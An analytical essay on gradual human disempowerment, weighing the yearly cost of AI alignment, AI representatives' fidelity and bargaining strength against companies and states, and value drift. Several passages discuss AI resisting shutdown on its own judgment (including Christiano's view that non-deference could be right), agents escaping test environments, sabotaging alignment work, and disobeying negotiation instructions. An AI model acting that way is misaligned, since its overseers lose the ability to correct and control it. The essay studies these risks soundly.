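Aligning an AI representative, so that it serves its principal accurately, may require people to give up performance, speed or money, either once or every year. Christiano's argument that people can copy a rival's strategy holds up well if they make this sacrifice once, but much less well if they make it every year. For example, an insurer that spends 3 percent more than its rivals every year is worse placed than one that pays once for a safer system and then keeps up with them.

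### A single cost and a yearly one

A toy model gives a sense of the difference. People, together with the AI systems that serve them faithfully, start with a share *h*₀ of the world's resources, and unaligned AI holds the rest. Both sides grow, but the human side's yearly growth rate is lower by *c*. After *t* years, people's share is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀e^(−*ct*) / (*h*₀e^(−*ct*) + 1 − *h*₀)

The term e^(−*ct*), where e is about 2.718, is the factor by which the human side has shrunk relative to the unaligned AI. People who start with 99 percent have 99 times as much as the AI, so their share falls to half when this factor reaches 1/99.

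| Cost of alignment | What happens to people's 99 percent |
|---|---|
| A single loss of 10 percent, then equal growth | It falls to 98.9 percent and stays there |
| *c* = 0.01 | It falls to half after about 460 years |
| *c* = 0.1 | It falls to half after about 46 years |
| *c* = 0.5 | It falls to half after about 9 years |

The starting share matters a lot. If people began with 60 percent, a yearly handicap of 0.1 would reduce their share to 50 percent in about four years, while a one-time loss of 10 percent would leave them with 57 percent.

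The model leaves out war, theft and law. People with 99 percent of resources could tax unaligned AI or shut it down, and Christiano himself noted that a majority can often just stop a minority from doing harm. The model also treats people as one group, assumes no new unaligned AI appears after the start, and uses resources as a stand-in for influence. A falling share also doesn't mean poverty. If the unaligned AI's resources grew at a rate of 0.2 and people's at 0.1, people would be about 100 times richer by the time their share fell from 99 percent to half.

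Most importantly, the model keeps the yearly handicap, *c*, constant. If it started at 0.1 but halved every five years, people would never fall below about 98 percent. The handicap is therefore dangerous only if it lasts, or if it starts so large that people lose their lead before they can reduce it.

One participant in an online debate about the gradual disempowerment paper thought the main disagreement was whether people would have to keep sacrificing competitiveness for alignment forever, as the other side expected, or whether one sacrifice might be enough. Even a single sacrifice could be large. In the participant's example, two AI companies race, and either could be ahead by up to three months. One doesn't care whether people keep control. The other stops for a month to work on alignment, which has an even chance of succeeding. If the winner takes everything, the careful company has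 a one-in-three chance of winning the race and a one-in-six chance of winning it with an AI it controls. If alignment required no delay and were certain to work, that second chance would be about one in two.

### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano gave a reason to expect AI systems that represent people accurately to be at a lasting disadvantage. AI systems can learn by trial and error to achieve any goal whose results people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants someone's vote can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping that voter work out which candidate would bring about the society they want is much harder, because nobody can quickly tell whether the help worked. Machine learning widens this gap by trying far more strategies than people could.

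People already run into this problem when they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives as examples test scores for education and step counts for health, and discusses when maximising a proxy does harm. A pupil who memorises past exam papers may raise her score but learn very little.

For the saver with the pension, the proxy is her balance. A system can check her balance every day, but it can't check for decades whether she got the retirement she wanted. Christiano distinguishes wealth on paper from effective control over resources. He imagines investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to change something in the world. Eventually, in his scenario, their advisers only manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

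People could improve the proxies for a while. For example, the saver might count only money she had withdrawn and spent. But each new measure gives AI systems a new target, and Christiano expects the economy to become too complicated for human reasoning to keep up. People would then need AI to design the measures, and would have to measure how well it designed them, so the loss could recur every year.

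Still, an AI system can compete on a person's behalf without measuring her happiness. Money and computing power are easy to count, so a faithful system can pursue them by the same trial and error as an unfaithful one. The faithful system's lasting disadvantage is the extra work of making sure she still controls the money. That work could be small if new ways of losing control appear slowly.

Ownership can become a formality. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit pointed to Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings could spend the money its predecessors collected, but today's king has hardly any say over the money it collects in his name. Another commenter replied that kings lost their power largely through rebellions and beheadings, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of control.

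### Respecting a principal's mistakes

Wei Dai objected to Christiano that an AI system which respects its principal's mistakes will lose to one with no principal. This suggests another yearly cost, the returns lost to those mistakes. Suppose the saver's system would earn 8 percent a year if she left it alone, but she panics and sells in bad years, lowering the average to 7 percent. Her handicap is a little under 0.01. If everyone behaved like her, people's share would take nearly 500 years to fall from 99 percent to half.

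The same habits would shrink people's share of resources more quickly in a faster-growing economy. If unaligned systems doubled their resources every year, and people's systems stood idle for one month a year waiting for instructions, people's share would fall to half of all resources in about 80 years.

Dai compared the principal to someone playing chess against a superhuman program. She may know her opponent is getting into better positions, but she can't stop this unless she hands every move to a program of her own that simply plays to win.

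Christiano answered that a representative should act on what its principal would want on reflection. Dai thought this raised a new problem, because a system might conclude that its principal would, on reflection, want it to keep running, and resist when she tried to switch it off. Christiano thought that if a well-calibrated system with a good understanding of people decided not to defer, it would be right on average.

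The saver can therefore reduce the yearly cost by letting her system overrule her mistakes, but then she depends on it to tell a mistake from a change of mind. She may want it to stop her from selling her shares out of fear, but she won't want it to stop her if she's selling because she has decided to retire early.

### A successor that may not be aligned

Even an honest and obedient AI could leave its user with a bad choice. In the online debate about the gradual disempowerment paper, one defender of its argument imagined an AI that offers to build its user a more capable successor. The successor would let her beat her rivals if it were aligned with her, but there is only a 90 percent chance that it would be. She might well accept if she expected her rivals to accept similar offers.

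If each successor has a 90 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that all of them are aligned falls to 48 percent after seven successors and below 10 percent after 22, even though each gamble may look reasonable by itself. With a new successor every six months, reaching seven takes three and a half years.

If each person's gamble were independent, people as a group would lose about a tenth of their resources in each round. Their share would fall from 99 percent to about 47 percent after seven rounds, even before the unaligned successors began to grow faster. If everybody used the same successor, they would all keep or lose everything together.

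Refusing the offer could be just as bad. If the successors raised her rivals' growth rate by 0.5 a year, people who refused would fall to half in about nine years, as the bottom row of the table shows.

But the chance that each successor is aligned need not stay at 90 percent. If the chance of failure halved with each generation, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the chance of never getting an unaligned successor would level off at about 81 percent, however many successors followed. The remaining risk of about 19 percent is still serious, but most of it would come from the first few successors.

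The same debater expected that even if researchers solved alignment, people would still have to spend time and money testing whether a particular system was aligned. If the system turns out to be aligned, a reckless buyer who skipped the tests and used it at once has lost nothing and gained time over a careful buyer who waited for the results.

### Values that are expensive in themselves

Better alignment research would not remove every competitive disadvantage. In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished the difficulty of making AI serve good values from disadvantages that come with the values themselves. He gave the example of someone who hires a guard to protect her children. The guard does the work, but her values direct it. Similarly, AI could do all the work under the direction of human values, and those values could still lose to others.

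This could happen because a person won't lie or steal to win. She may also need to protect fragile human bodies, refuse strategies that cause suffering, or want time to think before doing something irreversible. A representative that served her perfectly would accept all these restrictions, but a rival whose principal didn't share her scruples could ignore them.

Carlsmith's extreme case is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn nearly everything there to reach the next galaxy 1 percent faster. A person who wanted to use the galaxy would not do this, and neither would an AI that wanted to turn it into paperclips. Those two could agree to slow down, because both would lose from the waste. The locust-like agent would have no reason to join them, because it wants to burn resources.

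Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require people to restrain such value systems, and he worries about how much central control this would take. He is also unsure how bad unrestrained competition would be, because locust-like agents would need intelligence and might be conscious. One commenter on the talk gave perhaps an 80 percent chance that defence beats attack in space, and estimated that ignoring the locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation.

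Some expensive values cost people only a fixed amount. A participant in the debate about the gradual disempowerment paper estimated that feeding everybody would cost about 1 percent of world output. If all income came from capital, people could set aside 1 percent of their wealth once and live on the returns forever. Another participant pointed out that keeping everyone as comfortable as people are today would cost much more. But this cost too would become a smaller share of a growing economy. A refusal to lie, by contrast, could put people at a disadvantage in every negotiation, however rich they became.

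### Would partial alignment last?

Davidson doubts that AI systems would stay partly aligned for long enough to disempower people gradually. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he imagines people having millions of superintelligent systems work on alignment for years, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If the systems were aligned enough to make some progress, they would produce better-aligned successors, which would make more progress. This would shrink *c* in the toy model towards zero.

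If the systems were too misaligned to make progress, they might be sabotaging the work on purpose, which is the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. Or they might not want to help, but also not want to hide this from people. Davidson thinks that in the second case people would probably notice and look for a remedy.

Davidson's argument depends on people being able to recognise progress. Alignment is hard to measure, so researchers could end up rewarding AI systems for work that only looks convincing. He accepts that moderate misalignment might persist, because alignment could get harder as AI systems became more intelligent and their work more complex. People might also learn how to make AI truthful and faithful and then choose not to.

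He developed these doubts into a scenario in which about 20 leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs, and hundreds of other firms adapt those companies' systems for customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that return a tiny amount of value to their users and divert more than 99 percent to ends worthless to people. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down the loss, and they adopt ideologies that excuse it. Some sensible people invest their money and keep some control for a time, but they too have to use misaligned AI to hold on to their share, and they are a shrinking minority.

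People's share of wealth could fall quickly. If they owned 99 percent of all wealth but received only 1 percent of new wealth, their share would fall to half once the economy had doubled, and to about a quarter once it had doubled again.

Davidson found his scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought cultural changes that large were unlikely. He also expected fewer people to hold power, which would make it easier for them to agree on a remedy.

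Kulveit replied that gradual disempowerment doesn't require misalignment in the ordinary sense. He thinks it could happen even if AI systems do what their developers want and settle conflicts between those wishes without egregious errors. Davidson disagreed, saying that if AI settled such conflicts as well as a fairly competent person, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

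### How well AI predicts a person's choices

Experiments with current AI systems can test one part of a representative's job, which is predicting what a particular person would choose. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI system that would choose for them. The participants later made 13 new choices themselves. Using results from 267 people, Ellis and Huang tested how many of the new choices Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could match.

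| What the system received | New choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Random guessing would match half the choices. A standard economic model fitted to each person's earlier choices matched 75 percent, so the AI system was about as good as existing methods at learning from those choices. As few as two well-chosen examples were as useful as the written instructions.

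People were poor at describing their own preferences. When Claude wrote the instructions based on a person's earlier choices, the match rate rose to 73 percent. Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long as the average participant's.

Participants were no better at choosing a representative. Each chose between a system that learned from her choices and one that followed her instructions. When one was more accurate, only 56 percent picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. This casts doubt on the assumption, in the theorem about competing AI providers, that the user can tell which system serves her best.

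A larger study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), covered many more kinds of opinion. It tested "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. The researchers gave each model one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the model's answers with that person's in 19 new studies. The studies involved 1,784 people and measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would apply for a job or share an article.

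Accuracy here depends on how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation measures how well the twins capture differences between people, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

| Source of the answers | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
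| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Model with more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins built from hundreds of a person's answers were hardly more accurate than twins built from facts such as age, income and political party. The extra answers did make it easier to tell people apart using the twins, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.20. The main tests used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no overall improvement.

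The errors also followed patterns. The twins gave less varied answers than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so the people with the least influence today might get the worst representatives. The twins were also more accepting of hiring algorithms than the people they imitated, and less bothered by online targeting. A representative with this bias might too readily let other companies' AI systems make decisions about the person it represents.

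No system could match a person perfectly, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the data behind these twins, reports that participants repeated their own earlier answers with about 82 percent accuracy. On the same questions, according to Peng and colleagues, the twins reached 72 percent, or 88 percent of the participants' own accuracy. But many of the questions came from well-known experiments that may have been in the models' training data, so the results on new questions are a better guide.

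### Which errors would cost people influence

A system that wrongly guesses 26 percent of a person's choices can cost her much less than 26 percent of her wealth. In Ellis and Huang's study, the system given a person's earlier choices matched 99 percent of her easy choices, most of which were between lotteries that differed greatly in value. It matched only about 70 percent of the harder ones, where a wrong guess often matters less. If, for illustration, the average wrong guess cost 2 percent of the money at stake, a 26 percent error rate would cost about 0.5 percent of the total.

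Many errors wouldn't make a representative less competitive. If the saver's system wrongly thinks she likes cruises, it may waste some of her money, but it still earns as much as before. She can also correct the error later, which is the advantage of flexible influence.

To keep her in the competition, her AI needs to be accurate from the start about things such as how much risk she'll accept, what she refuses to do to win, and what she counts as being in control. The lottery experiment tested only the first. An error about control could do much more harm than a thousand errors about cruises, because it might leave her unable to correct the others.

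But some decisions can't wait. A system that votes or consents to medical treatment on her behalf has to know what she wants at the time.

### Representing people in a group

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI representatives with 746 Americans, who took part in three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In the first, participants argued their own case in a group of AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed them and argued for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and decided the budget alone.

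On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated their satisfaction at 7.6 when they took part themselves, 6.9 with a representative and 6.1 with the single system. They generally thought their representatives had described their views accurately. But both results rely on people's own judgements, and participants in the lottery experiment were often wrong about which system matched them better.

People's preferred budgets also changed after discussion, by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 points when they spoke for themselves. Some of this may have been ordinary inconsistency rather than a change of mind, but a representative that relies on one interview could defend a position the person no longer holds.

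Some representatives also had more effect on the result than others. In 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people, agents moved the budget closer to their principals' wishes if they wrote more, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later. When the agents had to write a policy in words, they agreed as soon as they could. One human participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled". Agents that agree this readily could lose in a negotiation even if they know exactly what their principals want.

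*Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where AI representatives deliberate for their users. A representative can join a discussion without asking its user, but only if it judges that it has enough information about her in memory to speak for her. This safeguard works only if the representative can detect when it has too little information.

AI representatives can also fail when they negotiate. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports failures in a controlled test where AI agents had to turn private goals into joint plans by talking to each other. It also warns that agents may reveal too much about their users. If the saver's representative revealed the lowest price she would accept for her house, a buyer would have little reason to offer more.

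### Staying within instructions

A system can know what its principal wants and still do things she hasn't allowed. Anthis and colleagues cite many incidents in which groups of AI agents escaped test environments and gained access to outside companies' internal systems. These incidents show that capable systems can exceed their limits, but not how often they would in ordinary work.

Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 actions by the company's own agents, which gives a rough idea of frequency. At that rate, a representative that took 1,000 actions a day would have one blocked about every seven weeks, and a million such representatives would have more than 21,000 blocked every day. Some of those actions would have been harmless, and the monitor may have missed some harmful ones.

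None of these studies measures *c*, the yearly handicap in the toy model. Researchers could make a first estimate by giving two versions of the same AI system equal budgets in a simulated market and comparing their growth. One version would have to keep its principal informed, accept her corrections and stay within her limits, while the other would only have to make money. If the handicap shrank as researchers repeated the test with more capable models, that would support Davidson's expectation that AI would help finish the work of alignment. If it stayed the same or grew, even a large human majority could eventually lose its lead.

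## Could individuals' AI systems hold their own against those of companies and states?

An AI representative could model its principal's wishes exactly, stay within her instructions and still lose because the companies and governments it deals with have better AI. This is one of Kulveit's main reasons for doubting that individual representatives would solve gradual disempowerment.

### Why organisations might gain more from AI than people do

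In an example Kulveit invented, people hold 60 percent of the world's agency, and companies and states hold 20 percent each. Agency here means roughly the capacity to pursue goals, so companies and states have some too. Nobody has measured it, and it isn't obvious what the unit would be.

If only individuals had AI, companies and states would become weaker relative to them. But Kulveit thinks it would be strange to expect everyone to have a personal AI while the AI developers and the US government had none. If AI makes people, companies and states all five times as effective, the split between them stays at 60/20/20. If it makes people twice as effective and companies and states ten times as effective, people's share falls from 60 to 23 percent, even though they can do more than before.

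Kulveit expects organisations to gain more than individuals, partly because they can buy more computation. Someone who sues a big company today probably faces a better legal team, but the lawyers on both sides have human brains. Hiring 100 lawyers doesn't give the company one who is 100 times cleverer, and the 100 spend much of their time telling each other what they know, so one person with a good lawyer can outwit it. Kulveit would expect to lose if he had a cheap AI model and the company had its best model with all the computing power it could use.

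Human brains also serve individuals better than they serve companies, because a company has to divide its thinking among many employees, who lose information and wait for each other's decisions. AI could remove much of this inefficiency, so companies could gain more from it than individuals, who have less inefficiency of this kind. Kulveit would bet that Google is easier to upload to a computer than any one human being.

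Even if companies could use only the same model as everyone else, they could run many more copies of it. A company's copies would all work toward the same goal and could pool all their information. The AI systems representing individuals might struggle to act together because they would serve people who want different things.

### Pooling strength, and the value of extra intelligence

One reader of Kulveit's post replied that AI representatives of people with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. Suppose 500 tenants rent from the same company, and few know what their neighbours pay. Their representatives could compare all 500 leases within minutes, and if each tenant put in $20, they could spend $10,000 on computing power for a single negotiation. This would work well for the rent, which everyone wants to be lower, but less well if half wanted new lifts and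 the other half wanted better heating.

Christiano's list of possible failures included AI systems forming coalitions more easily than people, but he didn't expect this to matter much. He thought people who want flexible influence already have reasonable ways to coordinate. For example, tenants can agree to split a rent reduction equally without agreeing on how to spend it.

Companies may also find coordination harder than Kulveit suggests. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn that a team of AI agents can act in misaligned ways even if developers trained each member to be aligned. Their teams could also accomplish more than single agents at tasks such as coding and brainstorming. A company that ran on thousands of agents might therefore become more effective but harder for its managers to control.

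Extra intelligence may also bring diminishing returns. If a landlord keeps a deposit that the lease plainly tells him to return, a tenant's modest AI system can find the clause, and the landlord's system can't change what it says, even with a thousand times the computing power. A stronger computer seldom helps in top-level correspondence chess either, since nearly all games end in draws. But in a dispute over a complicated merger, a weaker system has many more chances to miss something. A company with the stronger system could also make disputes more complicated on purpose, for example by writing a 400-page lease.

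Kulveit acknowledges that the effect of unequal intelligence is unclear. His research group tried to study how AI systems of different strength bargain, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. He still favours giving people AI representatives, since otherwise only companies and states would have them. But he thinks people would also need something like a state designed to empower its citizens.

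### What a weaker agent costs

Suppose a shop will sell a laptop for no less than $900 and a customer will pay no more than $1,100. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they are bargaining over a $200 surplus.

| | Even split | Shop gets 60 percent of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,000 | $1,020 |
| Customer's gain | $100 | $80 |
| Shop's gain | $100 | $120 |

With a slightly weaker agent, the customer pays only 2 percent more but loses a fifth of her gain. If her household makes 50 purchases like this a year, it loses $1,000 a year. Invested at 5 percent, that money would have grown to about $121,000 after 40 years. If the household would otherwise have saved $5,000 a year, it ends up with a fifth less wealth, however long it saves. A lower rate of growth would instead cost it a larger share of its wealth each year.

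Sellers who deal with a million such households gain $1 billion a year from the same 2 percent. They could profitably spend hundreds of millions on better agents, while no single household should spend more than $1,000 a year on one. But households can share the cost of an agent, as they already do with other software. A million subscribers paying $100 a year each could fund an agent that costs $100 million a year to develop and run.

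Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, also found a loss of about 2 percent when buyers had weak agents. They had nine AI models haggle over real cars, houses and electronic devices in a simulated market. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, with up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

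To measure the effect of unequal strength, Zhu and colleagues used the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent, and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. They compared results across the 39 negotiations in which every pairing of agents reached a deal.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from retail price | Payment compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
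| Strong | Strong | 6% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | Strong | 3% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Strong | 3% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | Strong | 5% | 1.1% higher |
| Strong | GPT-3.5 | 17% | 14.1% lower |
| Strong | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 13% | 7.6% lower |
| Strong | Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 11% | 6.9% lower |

A weak agent hurt sellers far more than buyers. The listed price probably protected the buyers. Two strong agents settled about 6 percent below it, so even a buyer who paid the full price would have paid only a little over 6 percent more than that. A custom insurance policy has no listed price, so someone negotiating for one would lack this protection. People are also often sellers, for example when they negotiate their pay or sell a house.

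Weak sellers also lost a larger share of their profit than the drop in price suggests, because their costs stayed the same. If a seller pays $80 for an item and sells it for $90.50 instead of $100, the price falls by 9.5 percent but the profit falls by nearly half. Across all the negotiations, most models made nearly ten times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

Some agents made worse mistakes than haggling badly. The smaller Qwen model went over its budget in about 12 percent of cases, compared with less than 1 percent for the most careful model. Several agents disobeyed instructions by telling the seller their budget, then accepted a price above the listed one. Agents also bargained less when they had more to spend, and buyers with the largest budgets got an average discount nearly 9 percentage points smaller than those with the smallest.

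The results give some support for diminishing returns. Doubling the size of the Qwen model roughly halved the buyer's overpayment, although the larger model was still much weaker than DeepSeek-R1. But all nine models are now old, and the gap between a cheap model and the best one may have changed. No real customers took part, so the study can't show whether people would notice a bad deal.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* used real people and their belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office received $100 each, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted to negotiate. Claude agents then spent a week posting listings, haggling and closing deals for them on Slack. Anthropic ran four parallel markets. In two, everyone had Claude Opus, and in the other two, some people had Claude Haiku, a less capable model.

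In Anthropic's marketplace experiment, Opus negotiated better prices, and people with weaker agents did not know they were getting worse deals, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. AI Insight Log's *Anthropic's AI‑Powered Marketplace* puts the difference at about $4 per item, which would matter much more for a $20 lamp than for a $300 bicycle. The traders were colleagues at one company and may have bargained more gently than strangers would.

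Someone whose agent sells a lamp for $18 never finds out that another agent would have got $22. Customers who can't tell that their agent is weak won't switch to a better one, so competition between AI providers may do little to help them. A consumer organisation could reveal the difference by having several agents make the same purchases and publishing the prices each one got.

Bargaining skill also affects how much there is to divide. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, found that more capable AI agents realised more of the available surplus and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. A company might therefore want its customers to have competent agents, up to a point, because a poor one could ruin a sale that would have benefited both sides.

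A better agent can't make up for a lack of alternatives. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), buyers' agents did worse against a monopoly seller whichever model they used. The effect was strongest when buyers wanted a single item and had no alternatives, while those who could choose a substitute kept some room to negotiate. Similarly, if one company owns all the flats in a town, a brilliant agent may not get a tenant a much lower rent than an average one would. One reader of Kulveit's post hoped that technologies such as nuclear fusion would eventually let people leave a society that disempowers them and live in space colonies. Being able to leave would improve their bargaining position, but companies and states would probably control those technologies first.

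### Whom would an organisation's AI obey?

Kulveit counts companies and states separately from people, which makes sense only if organisations pursue things that the people in them don't want. If a company's AI systems did what its directors wanted, the company's share of agency would belong to the directors. Some people would then have a great deal of influence, even if most had little.

Kulveit expects the systems to serve the organisation itself. He thinks chief executives and prime ministers already do this to a large extent, keeping the organisation strong in return for money, status and some power. A chief executive who decided that her company was big enough might soon lose her job.

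He sees two possibilities for the US government. If its AI systems are loyal to the state as a whole, officials will end up approving whatever the systems decide. If the systems are loyal to the president personally, the republic turns into a dictatorship, and he expects both citizens and the state to resist that.

Davidson asked what would make a government's AI so loyal to the state that it disempowered the officials in charge, and why those officials wouldn't foresee this and change its goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. A participant in the online debate about the gradual disempowerment paper made a similar point about companies, which exist to benefit their shareholders. Shareholders and directors want to keep their power, so they would vote against arrangements that took it away, and they could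 do this without waiting for other companies.

Kulveit doubted that people would get useful help from their AI advisers. He imagined someone asking a wise and honest AI whether society was on course to disempower people. The AI says that it is, and that preventing this would require massive reform of the government. But it can't advise on how to achieve that reform, because its overseers are loyal to the government. Davidson's officials would be better placed than this citizen, since they could choose the overseers. Kulveit's reply is therefore a better reason to expect concentration of power than to expect that nobody would be in control.

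In 2019, Christiano thought institutions were considerably weaker than people at gaining long-run influence, and he expected this to remain true for some time. He considered institutions with their own aims a real problem, though a smaller one than aligning AI, and was somewhat optimistic that the same principles would help with both. But institutions are weak partly because they depend on employees, who can refuse orders, leak documents or quit, so his view may not hold for institutions staffed by AI systems.

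People might also want an AI system that puts the organisation before its leader. US law requires the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to aim for maximum employment and stable prices, and one commenter in the debate pointed out that it basically does. If the bank used AI to set interest rates, many voters would want the system to refuse a president who demanded a cut just before an election. People would keep their influence because Congress could still change the bank's mandate.

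Many of an organisation's aims are not written in any mandate. No law tells a ministry to protect its own budget, but officials often do, and an AI system that learned from their past decisions might do the same. Davidson's officials could correct this only if they noticed it and wanted to, and they might not want to, because a larger budget benefits them too.

One reader of Kulveit's post thought that losing control to such systems might not be so bad if they valued human survival for its own sake. He compared this to the relationship between people and their pets. Many dogs live comfortably, but they have little say in where they live or whether they can have puppies.

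### The comparison with kings

Kulveit gives the example of the British king, who has hardly any say over the money the tax office collects in his name. This suggests that presidents and shareholders could keep their titles while AI systems made all the decisions.

The commenter who objected that kings lost their power through violence gave several examples. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded. His son regained the throne but had to accept new restrictions. James II defied Parliament again, and his opponents replaced him with a king who gave up most of the royal powers. Revolutionaries in France then beheaded Louis XVI. By the time Parliament peacefully asked for the remaining powers, British kings knew what could happen if they refused. The commenter thought the equivalent for AI would be that some countries are taken over violently and others then surrender peacefully.

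The objection is right about the decisive struggles, but some later changes resemble Kulveit's story. In 1760, George III gave Parliament the income from the royal lands in exchange for a fixed yearly payment. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708, although the law still allows it. These powers faded quietly, but only after Parliament had shown that it would win a fight. People who can still switch off their AI systems are more like kings before the civil war, when Parliament had not yet shown this.

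Rulers have also lost power to their own agents. *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* gives the example of Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, whose chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. In China, the Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor under house arrest. In business, a court can punish an agent who betrays his principal, but these rulers had no higher authority to turn to. A state that depended on AI for its courts and police might also have no higher authority to turn to if the AI betrayed it.

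But the people who deposed these rulers wanted power for themselves. An AI system without that ambition would have no reason to do the same, so palace coups are better evidence about power-seeking AI than about gradual disempowerment.

Another commenter pointed out that even medieval kings, who had complete power on paper, depended on wealthy lords and could lose the throne if those lords disliked them too much. Charles I lost the English Civil War partly because Parliament could raise more money and soldiers. A ruler whose obedient AI systems did the work of lords, soldiers and tax collectors could have more power than any king ever had.

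## Would people's preferences remain their own?

A ruler whose AI systems obey every order can still lose influence if somebody else shapes what she orders. The same is true of the saver with the pension. Suppose her AI representative avoids shares in arms makers because she objects to them. An arms maker that can't outwit her system might change her mind instead. Her system would then buy the shares, still following her preferences as accurately as before.

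The outcome would still depend on what she wants, but the arms maker would have partly shaped that. If a good argument about deterrence changed her mind, few people would say she had lost influence. It would be different if the company's chatbot had invented the facts, or had learned that she agrees to almost anything late at night. Most ordinary persuasion falls between these cases, and people disagree about where to draw the line.

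### Manipulable people and easily spread values

Two of the possible failures that Christiano listed for his strategy-stealing assumption concern persuasion. One is that people are easy to manipulate. The saver has to stay in charge of her representative at least until she has worked out what she wants in the long run, so a rival can attack it by manipulating her. An unaligned AI whose goal is to make paperclips may have no person in charge of it for a rival to manipulate. The saver therefore needs a defence, such as having her representative check what strangers tell her. But a system that screens everything she reads is also well placed to shape her views, so she has to trust it even more.

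The other failure is that some values may be easier to spread than others, even if every side has equally good AI. Suppose one party wants to spend a national pension fund now, another wants to save it for people not yet born, and both use identical AI systems. The saving party can copy its opponent's techniques, budget and timing, but not the message that everyone will have more money next month, because people won over by that message would want to spend the fund.

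A small difference in how often people switch sides could eventually change which side has a majority. If 3 in 100 supporters of saving switched to the spending party each year, and 2 in 100 supporters of spending switched the other way, the spending party would approach 60 percent support wherever it started. If it started at 10 percent, it would have a majority after 32 years.

*Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on Christiano's post, adds that values that are easy to argue for help an AI gain influence to the extent that people are an important part of its environment. This problem would therefore be most serious while people still had votes and money worth winning. Davidson notes a related limit in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. A minority that kept its own values could maintain its share of wealth by copying other people's investments,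 but it would lose a vote on how to use the resources of space.

### Cultures that depended on their members

Kulveit and colleagues think AI could also change which values spread. They treat beliefs, customs and stories as competing to spread, much as species do. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, like recipes or ways of settling disputes. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses or by force. But all of them have needed people to adopt them and pass them on. A community whose beliefs seriously harmed it tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the beliefs usually disappeared with it. This limit was loose enough for plenty of cruel customs to survive for centuries, but it made the most destructive cultures unlikely to last.

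Cultures that aren't cruel can also run into this limit. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, required celibacy and so depended on converts and adopted children. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. If AI systems had been able to preach the sermons, farm the land and make the furniture, the sect could have carried on without any members.

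Ideologies have needed healthy, productive believers to survive, which has limited how much they could harm people. Kulveit and colleagues expect this limit to weaken as AI systems take over the work and more of the conversation. An ideology hostile to people could then survive the damage it did to them.

They also expect culture to change faster, which would leave people less time to learn to resist harmful ideas the way they slowly learned to distrust spam.

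An early example of a pattern that AI helps to spread is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, newspapers reported them, and the reports ended up in the training data of later models. Some of those models can slip into a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, though, and developers now usually modify their models to keep it from reappearing.

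The argument shows that an old safeguard would weaken. It doesn't show that harmful cultures would win, because people might still reject them.

### Who chooses the culture?

Davidson accepts that harmful cultures used to hurt their followers economically and might stop doing so. But he replies that people would still be the customers. If they owned most of the wealth, AI systems would produce what people were willing to pay for, and people have strong instincts against dying. He also expects people to copy those who choose things that help them flourish, because those who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly and lose status.

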